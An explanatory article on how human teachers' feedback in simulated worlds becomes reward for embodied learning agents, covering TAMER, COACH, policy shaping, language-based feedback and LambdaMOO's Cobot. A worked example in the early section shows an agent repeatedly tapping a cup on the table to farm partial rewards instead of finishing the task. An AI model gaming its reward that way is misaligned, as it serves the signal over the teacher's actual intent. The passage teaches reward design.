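# How a human teacher's feedback in a simulated world becomes an embodied agent's reward

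## What does it mean for a teacher to define an agent's reward?

An embodied agent is a learning program that perceives and acts through a body, either a robot's or an avatar's in a simulated world. Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning. The program tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Usually a programmer writes the formula that determines the reward. For many everyday tasks, nobody knows how to write that formula well, but almost anyone can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Researchers have therefore let a human teacher watch the agent and approve, correct or compare what it does, and software turns those reactions into the reward.

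In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey of such methods, Najar and Chetouani (2020) trace the hope of teaching machines through human feedback to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that people might give a machine good sense organs and then teach it much as they teach a child. Most of the difficulty is in getting software to turn a teacher's reactions into a reward signal. When a teacher shouts "good!", for example, the software isn't told which movement earned the praise.

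### The vocabulary, on one task

For example, an agent with one arm and a gripper might have the task "put the cup on the table" in a simulated kitchen with a table and a cup on the floor.

The state is the whole situation at one moment, including where the arm, the cup and the table are and whether the gripper holds anything. An agent that has only a camera observes just part of the state. An action is anything the agent can do in one time step, such as moving the arm a few centimetres or opening the gripper. Each action leads to a new state, which is not always predictable, since a badly held cup may slip. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It usually assigns a probability to each action in a given state, such as 0.4 to raising the arm and 0.1 to opening the gripper. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of observations and actions, for either a whole episode or a clip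 of it.

The reward function assigns a number to each situation or action. The simplest one for this task pays 1 when the agent lets go of the cup on the table and 0 at every other moment. What the agent trains to maximise, though, is the return: the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ (gamma), sets how much less:

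G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If γ is 0.9, an agent that completes the task on its third action gets a return of 0.9², or 0.81. If it takes until the sixth action, the return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its current policy. Suppose the arm is holding the cup at the tabletop. The agent can let go, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or swing the arm away, which gives no reward. Under its current policy, it does each half the time, and after swinging away it always swings straight back. If V is the value of the starting position, then V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9² × V, so V is about 0.84. Actions have values too. The value of letting go is 1, and the value of swinging away is 0.9² × 0.84, or about 0.68.

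The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the state, or how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. Here letting go has an advantage of +0.16 and swinging away −0.16. If the agent improves until it lets go every time, the value of the state rises to 1 and the advantage of letting go falls to zero. Letting go is still the right action and earns the same reward, but it is no longer better than what the agent usually does. A person who calls out "good" might be judging either the action's reward or its advantage.

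An untrained agent has to estimate these values. In Q-learning, a common method described by Najar and Chetouani, the program stores an estimate for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it just took part of the way towards the sum of the reward received and γ times the best estimate available in the new state. If all the estimates start at zero and each update covers half the distance, the first success at letting go raises that action's estimate to 0.5 and the second raises it to 0.75. The estimate for swinging the arm back towards the table begins to rise only after the first success, and the estimates for earlier actions follow, one step further back at a time.

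That makes learning hard for a beginner. An arm that never grips the cup receives only zeros, so every action has the same estimate. In *Raising AI*, a paper on tutoring artificial learners, Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett describe how a tutor can help by adding rewards along the way. In their toy example, a Q-learning program had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach a goal worth 100 points. When they also subtracted 1 point for each bad move, it reached perfect behaviour in far fewer steps. They offer this as an illustration, not an experiment, but it explains why teachers seldom wait until the task is finished to react.

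### From intention to behaviour

Anyone can read a reward function that a programmer has written, but when a teacher defines the reward, it helps to distinguish the teacher's intention, the feedback, the learned reward and the resulting behaviour. The intention is what the teacher wants, such as a cup standing on the table, presumably upright and in one piece. The feedback is what the teacher gives, which might be button presses, words or preferences between two clips. Software infers the learned reward from this feedback, often in the form of a reward model, a neural network that predicts the teacher's verdict on situations the teacher never judged. The behaviour is what the policy does when trained on that reward.

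A teacher's intention may be incomplete before she gives any feedback. For example, she may never have considered whether a cup lying on its side counts as success. Even if she knows what she wants, her feedback may not convey it. If she presses the button half a second late, when the arm has already begun to swing away, she praises the swing instead of the action she meant to praise.

Even if the teacher's feedback is faultless, the learned reward may generalise badly. For example, every clip she approved might come from one camera and show the cup blocking part of the tabletop from view. A model that fits those clips perfectly might give a high score to any image in which the cup blocks part of the tabletop, including one where the cup hovers between the camera and the table.

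Rewarding a step towards a goal can lead an agent to repeat that step instead of reaching the goal. Suppose a teacher, wanting to encourage a beginner, praises the agent whenever the cup touches the table. The software records 0.3 for each touch and, as before, 1 for letting go. With γ at 0.9, touching the table and then letting go returns 0.3 + 0.9, or 1.2. Repeatedly touching the table and lifting the cup, without ever letting go, returns 0.3 / (1 − 0.81), about 1.58. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore tap the cup on the table for ever. Bieger and colleagues describe the same problem in chess, where a player who is rewarded too much for capturing pieces may pass up a certain win because a longer game offers more pieces to capture.

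If a cup never quite comes to rest, the teacher may have pressed the button too late, the reward model may be inaccurate, or the agent may have had too little training on an accurate one. Each problem needs a different remedy, but an observer can't tell from the final behaviour alone which one occurred.

### Where the teacher stands

Najar and Chetouani call it demonstration when the teacher performs the task and advice when the teacher communicates something without performing it. Advice about the next action is guidance, and advice about a past action is feedback. Feedback is evaluative when the teacher only judges what the agent did, and corrective when the teacher also supplies the action it should have taken. The teacher's location strongly affects how much of this they can offer.

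A teacher with an avatar is in the same world as the agent. She can put a cup on the table herself, hand it to the agent, or get in the way. Her feedback is an event in the agent's surroundings, such as a line of typed chat, and her presence changes the trajectory she is judging. But she sees only part of the world, and can miss the cup tipping if her avatar is facing the wrong way. Users of the text-based world LambdaMOO taught from inside the world when they rewarded and punished Cobot, a software agent that shared their rooms.

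Other teachers watch from outside the simulated world and give feedback live by pressing a button. Brown CS's *GeekWire Reviews James MacGlashan And Michael Littman's Work With Training Virtual Agents* (2016) describes a virtual dog that carried objects between rooms while non-programmers trained it with a green reward button and a red punishment button. Such an observer may see the whole scene but cannot touch anything in it. She can influence it only by pressing a button, which changes the policy that picks the agent's next actions. She also has to keep up with the agent. The researchers could vary the dog's pace, with movements taking from half a second to two seconds, and at the fast end a careful observer may still be reaching for the button when the next movement begins.

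A teacher who judges recordings does not have to respond in real time. He can replay a clip, slow it down or compare it with another, and he need not be present while the agent trains. His judgements cannot change the episode he is watching. They affect the agent only later, through what the software learns from many of them, as happened with the raters of the Playhouse agents, which act in a simulated playroom. He also sees only what the camera caught. Timing still matters because, as Najar and Chetouani point out, advice whose meaning depends on context has to be attached to a specific moment of the recorded attempt.

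### What a simulator supplies, and what it leaves out

The most obvious reason to use a simulated world is cost. A 2007 UgoTrade interview with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel contrasted cheap virtual bodies with robots, which had often proved expensive and slow to work with. IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008) adds that virtual worlds spare developers the constant trouble with physical sensors and actuators.

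The software can also reset the scene as soon as the agent drops the cup, putting objects back where they were or somewhere new. Bieger and colleagues started their toy learners close to the goal and moved the start further away as the learners improved. In the kitchen, this would mean starting with the cup already in the gripper and only later with it on the floor. Bieger and colleagues also found that it can help to stop an attempt and restart when the learner gets into an unproductive situation. Failures in simulation damage nothing real, which matters when an untrained policy is close to random.

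A simulator's most useful feature for checking whether a teacher's feedback worked is a scripted reward, a check that a programmer writes in code. Because the simulator holds the exact position of every object, a few lines can test whether the base of the cup is level with the tabletop, the cup is still and the gripper is empty. Researchers can train the agent on the teacher's feedback alone, then use the script to count how often the agent passes. But the script is only another person's attempt to write down the intention, and a cup balanced on the very edge of the table would pass this check.

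A simulation leaves out much of the world. A simulated cup has only the weight, slipperiness and glare that someone programmed. The exact coordinates that make a scripted reward easy to write can also make perception unrealistically easy if the agent can use them. The teacher's feedback may also be less complete, since a person who would wince at a real cup near an edge might let a virtual one pass. Success in a simulator is therefore good evidence that the feedback works, but weaker evidence that the agent would succeed in a real kitchen.

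### The trainable animals of Second Life

In 2008 a company called Novamente was preparing to release virtual pets in Second Life, an online world where people move and talk through avatars. *An Integrative Methodology for Teaching Embodied Non-Linguistic Agents* (Goertzel, Pennachin et al., 2008) describes how owners would teach these pets from inside that world, using a combination of imitation, reinforcement and correction.

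*Virtual pets that can learn* (2010), a blog's copy of a New Scientist report from March 2008, recounts a demonstration in which a man tells a dog to sit. The dog lies down, and he scolds it. He then sits down himself and tells the dog to try. When the dog sits, he says "Good!"

A lesson began with an announcement in the chat window, such as "I am going to teach you to sit", which marked what followed as an example of something named "sit". The avatar then performed the action. Second Life supplied the 3D coordinates of the avatar's legs, so the program did not have to find them in an image, as a robot would. Goertzel programmed a mapping from human leg movements to the dog's. But a dog cannot sit exactly as a human does, and the program could not know at first which parts of the performance mattered, so it tried variations and needed a way to rank them.

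This kind of search ranks candidates by a number called fitness. Each candidate here was a procedure, a small program for moving the dog's body, and Goertzel and colleagues drew its fitness from two sources. They used the teacher's examples to estimate it, ranking a candidate higher if its movements resembled the examples. They used the teacher's reinforcement to evaluate it: the dog carried out a candidate, and "good dog" or "bad dog" counted for or against it. Combining the two makes sense because a person will praise or scold only so many times, while a search may have to go through a great many candidates, and comparing a candidate with stored examples requires nothing more from the teacher. The teacher's reactions also provide information that the examples lack. When he demonstrates sitting, he also faces a certain way and takes a certain amount of time, and only his reactions to the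 dog's attempts show that neither has anything to do with sitting.

The program could search by hillclimbing, where it makes a small change to its best candidate and keeps the change if fitness goes up. It could instead use probabilistic evolutionary learning, where it maintains a population of candidates and builds new ones from patterns that the fitter members share.

Correction let the teacher intervene while a candidate procedure was running. For example, a dog learning to fetch might pick up the ball and then trot past its owner. Scolding would lower the fitness of the whole attempt, including the half that went well, while a correction at that moment would change the procedure at the point where it went wrong.

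Fitness is the closest thing these animals had to a learned reward, but it scored a whole procedure rather than each moment of it, which makes it more like a return than the reward in the cup example. The teacher also didn't control everything that drove the animal. Digital Trends listed goals that Novamente planned to build in from the start, including finding food, getting exercise, seeking novelty, avoiding danger, and earning rewards and love from the owner. The program recorded events and searched them for actions that tended to come before a goal was met. According to *Virtual pets that can learn*, a dog could in this way pick up the habit of touching its bowl when a person walked into the room, without anyone setting out to teach it. Novamente also intended to pool on its servers what all the pets had learned, so that a trick one dog had mastered would come more easily to the next,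 presumably including the first owner's idea of a proper "sit".

The 2008 paper describes the design of the Second Life application in detail. Its abstract covers the method, the software architecture and hopes for future language learning, but gives no success rate, number of teachers or comparison with another method. *A pragmatic path toward endowing virtually-embodied AIs with human-level linguistic capability* (2008), an abstract from the same project, says the method was being used to teach simple tricks and communicative acts. Goertzel gave the press more specific examples, saying he had taught his dogs to play fetch, to kick a ball, dribble and fake a shot, and to dance a simple series of moves, only by showing them how.

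The teacher in this case was the system's own designer, though there is no particular reason to doubt him. Sibley Verbek, whose company helped to build the pets, said that users could teach them "anything they want to", but a list of tricks from one expert teacher falls far short of supporting that. The list also doesn't show how much the praise contributed, since showing the pet what to do may have been enough. Deb Roy, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, liked the ideas but asked what results showed progress over earlier attempts of the same kind. A simple experiment could have answered much of this by having a dozen strangers teach one trick and counting the attempts each dog needed with praise and without it.

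## How does live approval become a learning signal?

With the Second Life pets, "good dog" counted towards the score of a whole trick, but most later methods apply feedback to single actions. The agent chooses an action every few seconds, or many times a second, and the teacher presses a button whenever she likes or dislikes what she sees. Each press gives the program a number, usually +1 or −1, and the time of the press. The programmer has to decide what the number measures, because the press alone doesn't determine it. Researchers have done this in four main ways.

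Suppose a virtual dog reaches a junction where it can turn left or right, and its ball lies to the right. It turns right, and the teacher presses +1. The next time, it turns right again, and the teacher, satisfied, does nothing. All four methods respond to the press by favouring the right turn, but they differ in how they treat the lack of feedback on the second turn.

### Reward to be added up over time

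The simplest method treats the press as ordinary reward. Najar and Chetouani describe programs that use it alone or add it to a programmed reward, and then run a standard algorithm such as Q-learning. Its update rule, in symbols, is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and "max" selects the best action available in that state. The learning rate α is the share of the gap each update closes.

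Suppose α is 0.5 and nothing of value follows the turn, so the γ term is zero. The press raises the value of turning right from 0 to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0), or 0.5. On the second visit the teacher doesn't press, because the dog has already got it right, but the program records the silence as a reward of 0. The value falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.5), or 0.25, and another silent visit would halve it again. If the program uses the softmax rule, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its value, the chance of turning right rises from 0.5 to 0.62 after the press and falls to 0.56 after the silence.

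When γ isn't zero, praise for picking up the ball also raises the value of the turn that led to it. That helps if the teacher praises only outcomes. But if she also praised the turn because it led to the ball, the program credits the turn twice for the same reason.

Knox and Stone (2014) noticed in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that researchers had been limiting this effect for years without remarking on it. With a programmed reward, γ is rarely below 0.9. Cobot, the LambdaMOO agent, used 0.7, at which a press five steps away counts for about a sixth of its full value, and a simulated cooking task used 0.75. A project with a prosthetic arm used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 0.13 of its full value. This heavy discounting is justified because it discourages loops like the cup tapping.

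### A quantity to predict and maximise at once

Setting γ to zero removes future rewards from the sum. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) make this choice for TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) because of how teachers give feedback. A programmed reward may arrive hundreds of steps after the action that earned it, and the program has to work out which action that was. An attentive teacher has already thought about where an action leads and reacts within a second or so, so her press is a complete judgment of what the agent just did. The program only has to learn to predict that judgment, which is an ordinary supervised learning problem, and then pick the action with the best prediction.

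If H is the teacher's real tendency to reward each action in each state, TAMER builds an estimate of it, Ĥ. With a separate estimate for every state and action, the update is

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [h − Ĥ(s, a)], only when h is not 0

where h is the feedback since the last step. The press moves the estimate for turning right from 0 to 0.5, just as before. On the silent visit the 2009 algorithm skips the update, and the estimate stays at 0.5. Knox and Stone's reason was that a silent teacher may have looked away, or may have stopped teaching because she is happy with the result.

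In practice Ĥ is a function of features of the situation, so a press about one situation also changes the predictions for similar ones. The predictions needn't be accurate as long as they rank the actions as the teacher would. Most reinforcement learners have to try actions at random, but Knox and Stone didn't find that their agent usually did. If the agent keeps doing something undesirable, the teacher keeps punishing it until the prediction for that action falls below the prediction for another. This works only if the teacher knows about the better action.

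Later versions handle silence in other ways. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, by Knox, Stone and Breazeal, used a "full" TAMER with a more elaborate way of dividing up feedback, detailed in Knox's doctoral thesis. *Deep TAMER* (2017), by Warnell and colleagues, introduced a version with a neural network as the predictor. One implementation of it stores past feedback and retrains on it every ten steps, so the teacher's earlier feedback continues to change the predictions while she is silent.

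### An estimate of advantage

Predicting the teacher's feedback works best if the teacher would always give the same feedback on the same step. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found in an online experiment that people's feedback on the same step depended on how the learner had behaved before. They concluded that feedback is less like a reward than like an action's advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the learner's current behavior.

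Their algorithm is COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. An actor-critic program has two parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values and computes after each step how much better things went than expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

On average δ equals the advantage of the action, and the program uses it to adjust the policy. COACH has no critic. The teacher's feedback f takes the place of δ, and the update is

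Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and ∇π is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more probable. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π stops common actions from gaining ground merely because the agent performs them more often.

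At the junction, θ holds one preference for turning left and one for turning right. Both start at 0, and softmax converts them into probabilities. After the press, the preference for right rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the preference for left falls by the same amount. The probability of turning right therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.62. On the silent visit, f is 0, so Δθ is 0 and the probability stays at 0.62.

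Silence fits the theory well. In the cup example, the advantage of letting go fell to zero once the agent did it every time. A teacher who judges by advantage should then stop giving feedback, and zero is the correct value to record for her silence. She may also praise a roundabout route while the dog is still getting lost, then scold it for the same route once it knows a shorter one, although in TAMER the praise and the scolding contradict each other.

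MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve. This condition is hard to meet because the teacher can't see the policy's probabilities and has to guess them from what the agent does, and a button with two or three settings can report an advantage only roughly.

Another experiment was designed so that TAMER reliably forgets. A wheeled robot had to stay still whenever it could see a ball, and drive forward if it could see only a cylinder. The teacher rewarded staying with many rapid presses, which add up to one large signal, and then taught the robot to drive towards the cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the teacher rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward. To see why, suppose TAMER predicted 5 for staying and 4 for driving. A press worth 1 is lower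 than predicted, so with α at 0.5 it lowers the prediction for staying to 3, below the prediction for driving. In COACH, any positive press makes staying more likely.

### A noisy vote on whether the action was correct

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, stop treating the press as an amount of anything. It is a label, "correct" or "incorrect", from someone who is sometimes mistaken or misheard. Let C be the probability that a label is accurate, and let Δ be the number of "correct" labels minus the number of "incorrect" ones for an action in a given state. The probability that the action is a good one is then

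C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With no labels, Δ is 0 and the formula gives a probability of 0.5. If C is 0.8, the press at the junction raises Δ to 1 and the probability to 0.8. Silence adds no label, so the probability stays at 0.8. A second press would raise it to 0.64 / 0.68, or 0.94, while an "incorrect" would instead cancel the first press and return it to 0.5. If C is 0.5, the teacher's labels are right only half the time, and the formula gives 0.5 however often she presses. If the teacher considers exactly one action correct, each action's score is C raised to its own Δ, multiplied by (1 − C) raised to the sum of the other actions' Δs. With two turns and one press, the scores are 0.8 for right and 0.2 for left.

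Policy shaping usually runs alongside ordinary learning from a programmed reward. The program multiplies the probabilities based on the teacher's labels by those based on the agent's own experience. If the labels put right at 0.8 and left at 0.2, and the dog's experience so far puts them at 0.3 and 0.7, the products are 0.24 and 0.14. Dividing 0.24 by the sum of the two products gives a 0.63 probability of turning right. The labels can therefore override a preference based on little experience, and the program doesn't need to set how many points of reward a button press is worth.

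Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping with a simulated teacher in small versions of the arcade games Pac-Man and Frogger, scoring each method on a scale where 0 matches the same learner with no teacher. With a faultless teacher who commented on every action, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding the feedback to the reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. With a teacher who was right only 55% of the time, policy shaping did about as well as no teacher, while adding the feedback to the reward scored −0.47 in Pac-Man. However, when the teacher commented half the time and was right 80% of the time, a method that gives praised actions a bonus when the agent chooses what to do beat policy shaping in Pac-Man, 0.25 to 0.13.

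The researchers also gave policy shaping the true value of C, an advantage no real program would have. When they gave it 0.55 instead of the true value of 0.8, most of the benefit disappeared.

The learner scored higher with real teachers than with the simulated one. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) set C to 0.7 and asked 26 volunteers to judge videos of Pac-Man. Over 1,000 games on one board, the learner averaged 426 points with no teacher, 444 with the simulated teacher and 462 with the volunteers. On a harder board, it averaged 354, 372 and 413. The volunteers recognised several ways to win, while the simulated teacher knew only one and marked everything else as wrong.

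The volunteers were silent for about 30% of the actions. Cederborg and colleagues found that counting each silence as approval improved the results, even with volunteers who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence as criticism. But at least part of the gain may have come from the videos rather than the volunteers, because the videos showed fairly competent play, and marking every action in them as good also worked better than marking every action as bad. The result therefore doesn't establish that people generally mean approval when they say nothing.

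### Which action was the press for?

So far we have assumed that each press is matched to the action the teacher meant to judge. This is nearly true in a game of Tetris with less than one move per second. In a faster task, the agent has moved on to other actions by the time the teacher presses.

Knox and Stone treat the teacher's reaction delay as uncertain. They choose a probability distribution for it, with nothing below 0.2 seconds, since nobody responds faster than that. Each recent step gets credit equal to the probability that the teacher was reacting to it, which is the area under the distribution between the step's beginning and end.

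In the Mountain Car task, where a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills to build up speed, a step lasted about 0.15 seconds, and the program treated any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press lands just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The program predicts the feedback for this weighted mixture, compares it with the actual press, and divides the correction in the same proportions. If every prediction starts at 0 and the learning rate α is 0.5, a +1 raises the predictions for those three steps by 0.125, 0.19 and 0.19. Some of that credit goes to actions the teacher didn't mean to reward, but these errors should largely even out over many presses, provided that the wrongly credited actions vary from press to press.

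COACH handles the delay with a fixed shift and a fading memory. MacGlashan and colleagues' robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and they applied each press to the action from six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds. The program also keeps an eligibility trace, a running total of the directions that would make recent actions more probable:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

At each step, the algorithm multiplies the old total by λ, a number below 1, and applies feedback to the whole trace. For ordinary presses λ was 0.95, so an action's share of the feedback halved in a little under half a second. A special +4 button used a λ of 0.9999, so the share took nearly four minutes to halve. With that button, the teacher could reward nearly everything the robot had done since the lesson began.

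Griffith and colleagues left the problem for later work. In the videos that Cederborg's volunteers judged, Pac-Man stood still for a moment after every move.

### What teachers achieved with these methods

For TAMER's first tests, Knox and Stone recruited nine people to teach Tetris and nineteen to teach Mountain Car. Each task had a scripted reward, based on lines cleared in Tetris and time taken in Mountain Car. The teachers knew about this reward and tried to raise it, but the agent never received it.

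In Tetris, after two practice runs, the teachers' agents cleared 65.89 lines per game on average by the third game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned from the game's own score:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
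| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The human teachers trained a decent player almost immediately, but then it stopped improving. Most of them quit giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the player any better. The best automatic method eventually cleared almost nine thousand times as many lines as the human-trained player.

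The results were closer in Mountain Car, where TAMER agents had a better total over twenty attempts than either of two tuned versions of Sarsa, an algorithm similar to Q-learning. But after about five attempts, the version of Sarsa tuned for longer training was doing as well per attempt as the TAMER agents, and it did somewhat better than the agents of the five worst teachers. The four teachers without a computer science background did at least as well as the rest.

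Knox, Stone and Breazeal then moved TAMER to Nexi, a wheeled robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The program received only the distance and angle to an object that the teacher could move around, and it chose between turning left, turning right, driving forward and staying put. Knox himself taught it five behaviours, including going up to the object, keeping a polite distance from it and turning away. The first took 27.3 minutes of active training. The other four took between 4.7 and 9.5 minutes each, after he had gained practice and changed his teaching strategy. Most of the failed sessions happened because the motion-capture cameras lost sight of the object, not because of the learning rule. The program went on using the object's last known position, so Knox was judging behaviour in a situation that the robot wasn't responding to. An audible alarm fixed this problem, which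 hardly arises in simulation.

With COACH, a robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, including the time to check that they worked. With TAMER, the same robot learned three of them. It failed on the two that the teacher built up from simpler parts, such as following a ball to the cylinder and then finding the cylinder without the ball. The comparison somewhat favours COACH, because the only teacher was one of its inventors and he used strategies that COACH was designed to exploit.

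The last step was to learn from the picture on the screen. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) put a neural-network version of COACH into the block-built game world of Minecraft and compared it with Deep TAMER. A network is very unlikely to learn to see from a few dozen button presses, so they first trained the image-processing part to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images collected by a randomly moving agent. They then froze that part and used the feedback to adjust only two small layers on top. They also pushed the policy's action probabilities towards equality, so that a few presses would be enough to change which action was most likely and the teacher could see the effect of her feedback.

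Deep COACH stores each press with up to ten steps that led to it, and at every step it retrains on a random sample of these stored windows. The policy therefore keeps changing while the teacher is silent, whereas in the original COACH silence leaves it unchanged. At the junction, the one press would keep making the dog more likely to go right while the teacher did nothing, against the pull towards equal probabilities.

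Both tasks took place in a room ten blocks square. The first was to reach a gold block in the centre, with a hidden score of +200 for reaching it and −1 for each step. The second was to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. Two of the researchers did the teaching, with the game slowed to a fifth of its normal speed. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than a hundred feedback presses. Arumugam and colleagues plot the scores but don't give the numbers. On the first task, both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER reached the block consistently after a few episodes, while the original COACH often failed to reach it.

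Deep COACH did better than Deep TAMER on the patrol task. It circled the room with occasional lapses, from which it almost always recovered. Deep TAMER stopped often as it circled, and in some trials it forgot the task permanently. It also got stuck alternating between left and right turns, because the periods over which it spread credit overlapped and praise for one turn was partly credited to the other. The teachers knew exactly how both programs worked, so we can't tell from this result how well an ordinary player would do.

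Researchers have largely replaced these methods with reward models, which they train on people's judgements of recorded behaviour and which then supply the reward while the agent practises alone. Arumugam and colleagues contrasted their work with an early version from 2017, in which people compared pairs of short clips. It needed only hundreds or thousands of human judgements, but the agent then had to take millions of steps. That is usually a worthwhile trade-off in a simulator, where steps are easy to run. Live feedback remains attractive where an agent can't practise for millions of steps, as with a physical robot in someone's home.

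### Remarks instead of button presses

A teacher who can talk will say more than "good" and "bad". In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), the program uses whatever the teacher chooses to say. It models her reward function as a weighted sum of task features and estimates the unknown weights w that would explain her remarks.

First, the program gives each remark a sentiment score. Then it works out what the remark is about, which depends on the kind of remark. "Good job" is evaluative, and concerns the features of whatever the agent has just done. "Top left would have been better" is imperative, and concerns the features of an action that the agent could have taken. "I think Yellow is bad" is descriptive, and names the feature itself. If f lists the features in question and ζ is the sentiment, the model is

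ζ ≈ f · w

and the program fits w by linear regression, updating its estimates after each remark.

Suppose a robot collects one pink square and one yellow circle, and the teacher says "good job", with a sentiment of +10. The program can conclude only that the two weights add up to about 10. If she then says that yellow circles are bad, with a sentiment of −16, the weight for the circle must be near −16 and the weight for the square near +26. The real program starts from a prior guess, so its weights would change less. A button press after the same trip would have credited both the circle and the square.

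Sumers and colleagues paired up 208 people online to find out how people talk to a learner. One person in each pair steered a robot around a screen for eight seconds at a time, collecting coloured shapes whose values they couldn't see. The other could see the values and sent chat messages between rounds. About 63% of the rounds included evaluative remarks, 34% descriptive and 6% imperative. Teachers tended to begin by describing what was valuable and switched to plain praise as the learner improved.

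The researchers then had programs learn from live human remarks. A program that used only the explicit sentiment did about as well as a neural network trained on the human conversations to predict the values directly. Another program, which also made assumptions about what speakers leave unsaid, came close to human learners, who could also see their score.

Unlike the button methods, this procedure produces a reward function in the full sense. COACH changes the policy directly from feedback, so there is no learned reward to inspect. Policy shaping keeps a tally of votes for each action in each state. TAMER's Ĥ resembles a reward function, but it predicts approval of a particular action in a particular place. If the ball is moved to the left of the junction, a model that has learned only the junction will still predict praise for turning right. A reward for holding the ball would still be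 useful, because the agent could work out the new route itself.

Knox and Stone later used Ĥ as a reward function in an algorithm called VI-TAMER, which plans ahead to collect as much predicted approval as possible. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this planning requires a model of how each action changes the world, and special rules for when an episode ends.

Sumers and colleagues could use the same weights in every round, even though each round had a new arrangement of twenty objects. But their reward function can express only the features that a programmer has listed, so a teacher could not have conveyed a preference about the order in which the robot picked things up. The agent also still has to find the behaviour that maximises the reward. This was simple in the game because the robot had only 124 possible collections in each round, and the program could compare them all.

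## What do people mean when they reward or punish an agent?

A program that learns from button presses has to make assumptions about how people give feedback. A program that adds up the presses as reward assumes that a satisfied teacher will keep pressing. TAMER assumes that the teacher would judge the same step the same way at a later time. Nearly every method assumes that a press refers to something the agent has already done, and most treat praise and punishment as equal and opposite. Experiments with real teachers have contradicted all of these assumptions.

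### Satisfied teachers go quiet

Cobot spent most of its time in LambdaMOO's Living Room, a busy public room that usually held between five and twenty users. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, 2006). It could keep quiet, bring up sport or politics in one of four ways, start one of two kinds of roll call, remark on the mood of the room, or introduce two users it had never seen interact. In a roll call, someone announces a sentiment, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who shares it joins in.

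Users could type "reward" or "punish" at Cobot whenever they liked. Many had been hugging and spanking it long before it could learn from this, so the researchers counted these gestures too, but gave them less weight. Feedback counted towards Cobot's most recent action, even when the user was responding to something else. For example, Cobot also answered questions by fixed rules, which were not part of its learning, so a hug for a good answer might count as a reward for a remark about baseball two minutes earlier.

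Over five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. The feedback came from 254 users, but 218 of them gave it 20 times or fewer. One woman, User M, gave feedback on 594 actions.

Cobot's average reward went down, though successful reinforcement learning usually makes it go up. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. First, tastes change, and LambdaMOO's users prized novelty, so a feature that delighted them at first could later irritate them. Second, people who are getting what they want see no need to keep saying so. If users had simply been getting fed up, one would expect more punishment to make up for the missing praise, but the total amount of feedback, counting praise and punishment together, also fell.

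The best evidence in the Cobot study comes from two keen trainers, User M and User S. The policy Cobot learned from User M chose roll calls with probability 0.99. User S gave feedback on 69 actions, and the resulting policy remarked on the mood of the room with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random choice. Both policies matched the pattern of rewards each user had given, and Cobot's behaviour shifted towards their preferences whenever they were in the room. But both users gave less and less feedback as the months went by.

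So rewards can fall even when the agent is learning successfully, and a program that records silence as zero treats a contented teacher the same as an indifferent one. But a policy that matches the teacher's feedback may still not match what she intended. The match doesn't tell us whether User M still enjoyed roll calls in the fifth month, because she would also have stopped typing "reward" if she had grown bored with them, and the logs would look the same.

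### Teachers who want different things

Cobot's users disagreed with one another, a problem that doesn't arise in a laboratory study with one teacher per agent. Isbell and colleagues had Cobot learn a separate value function and policy for each user, rather than pool everyone's feedback into a single estimate of value. Cobot then picked each action from a mixture of the policies of whoever was present.

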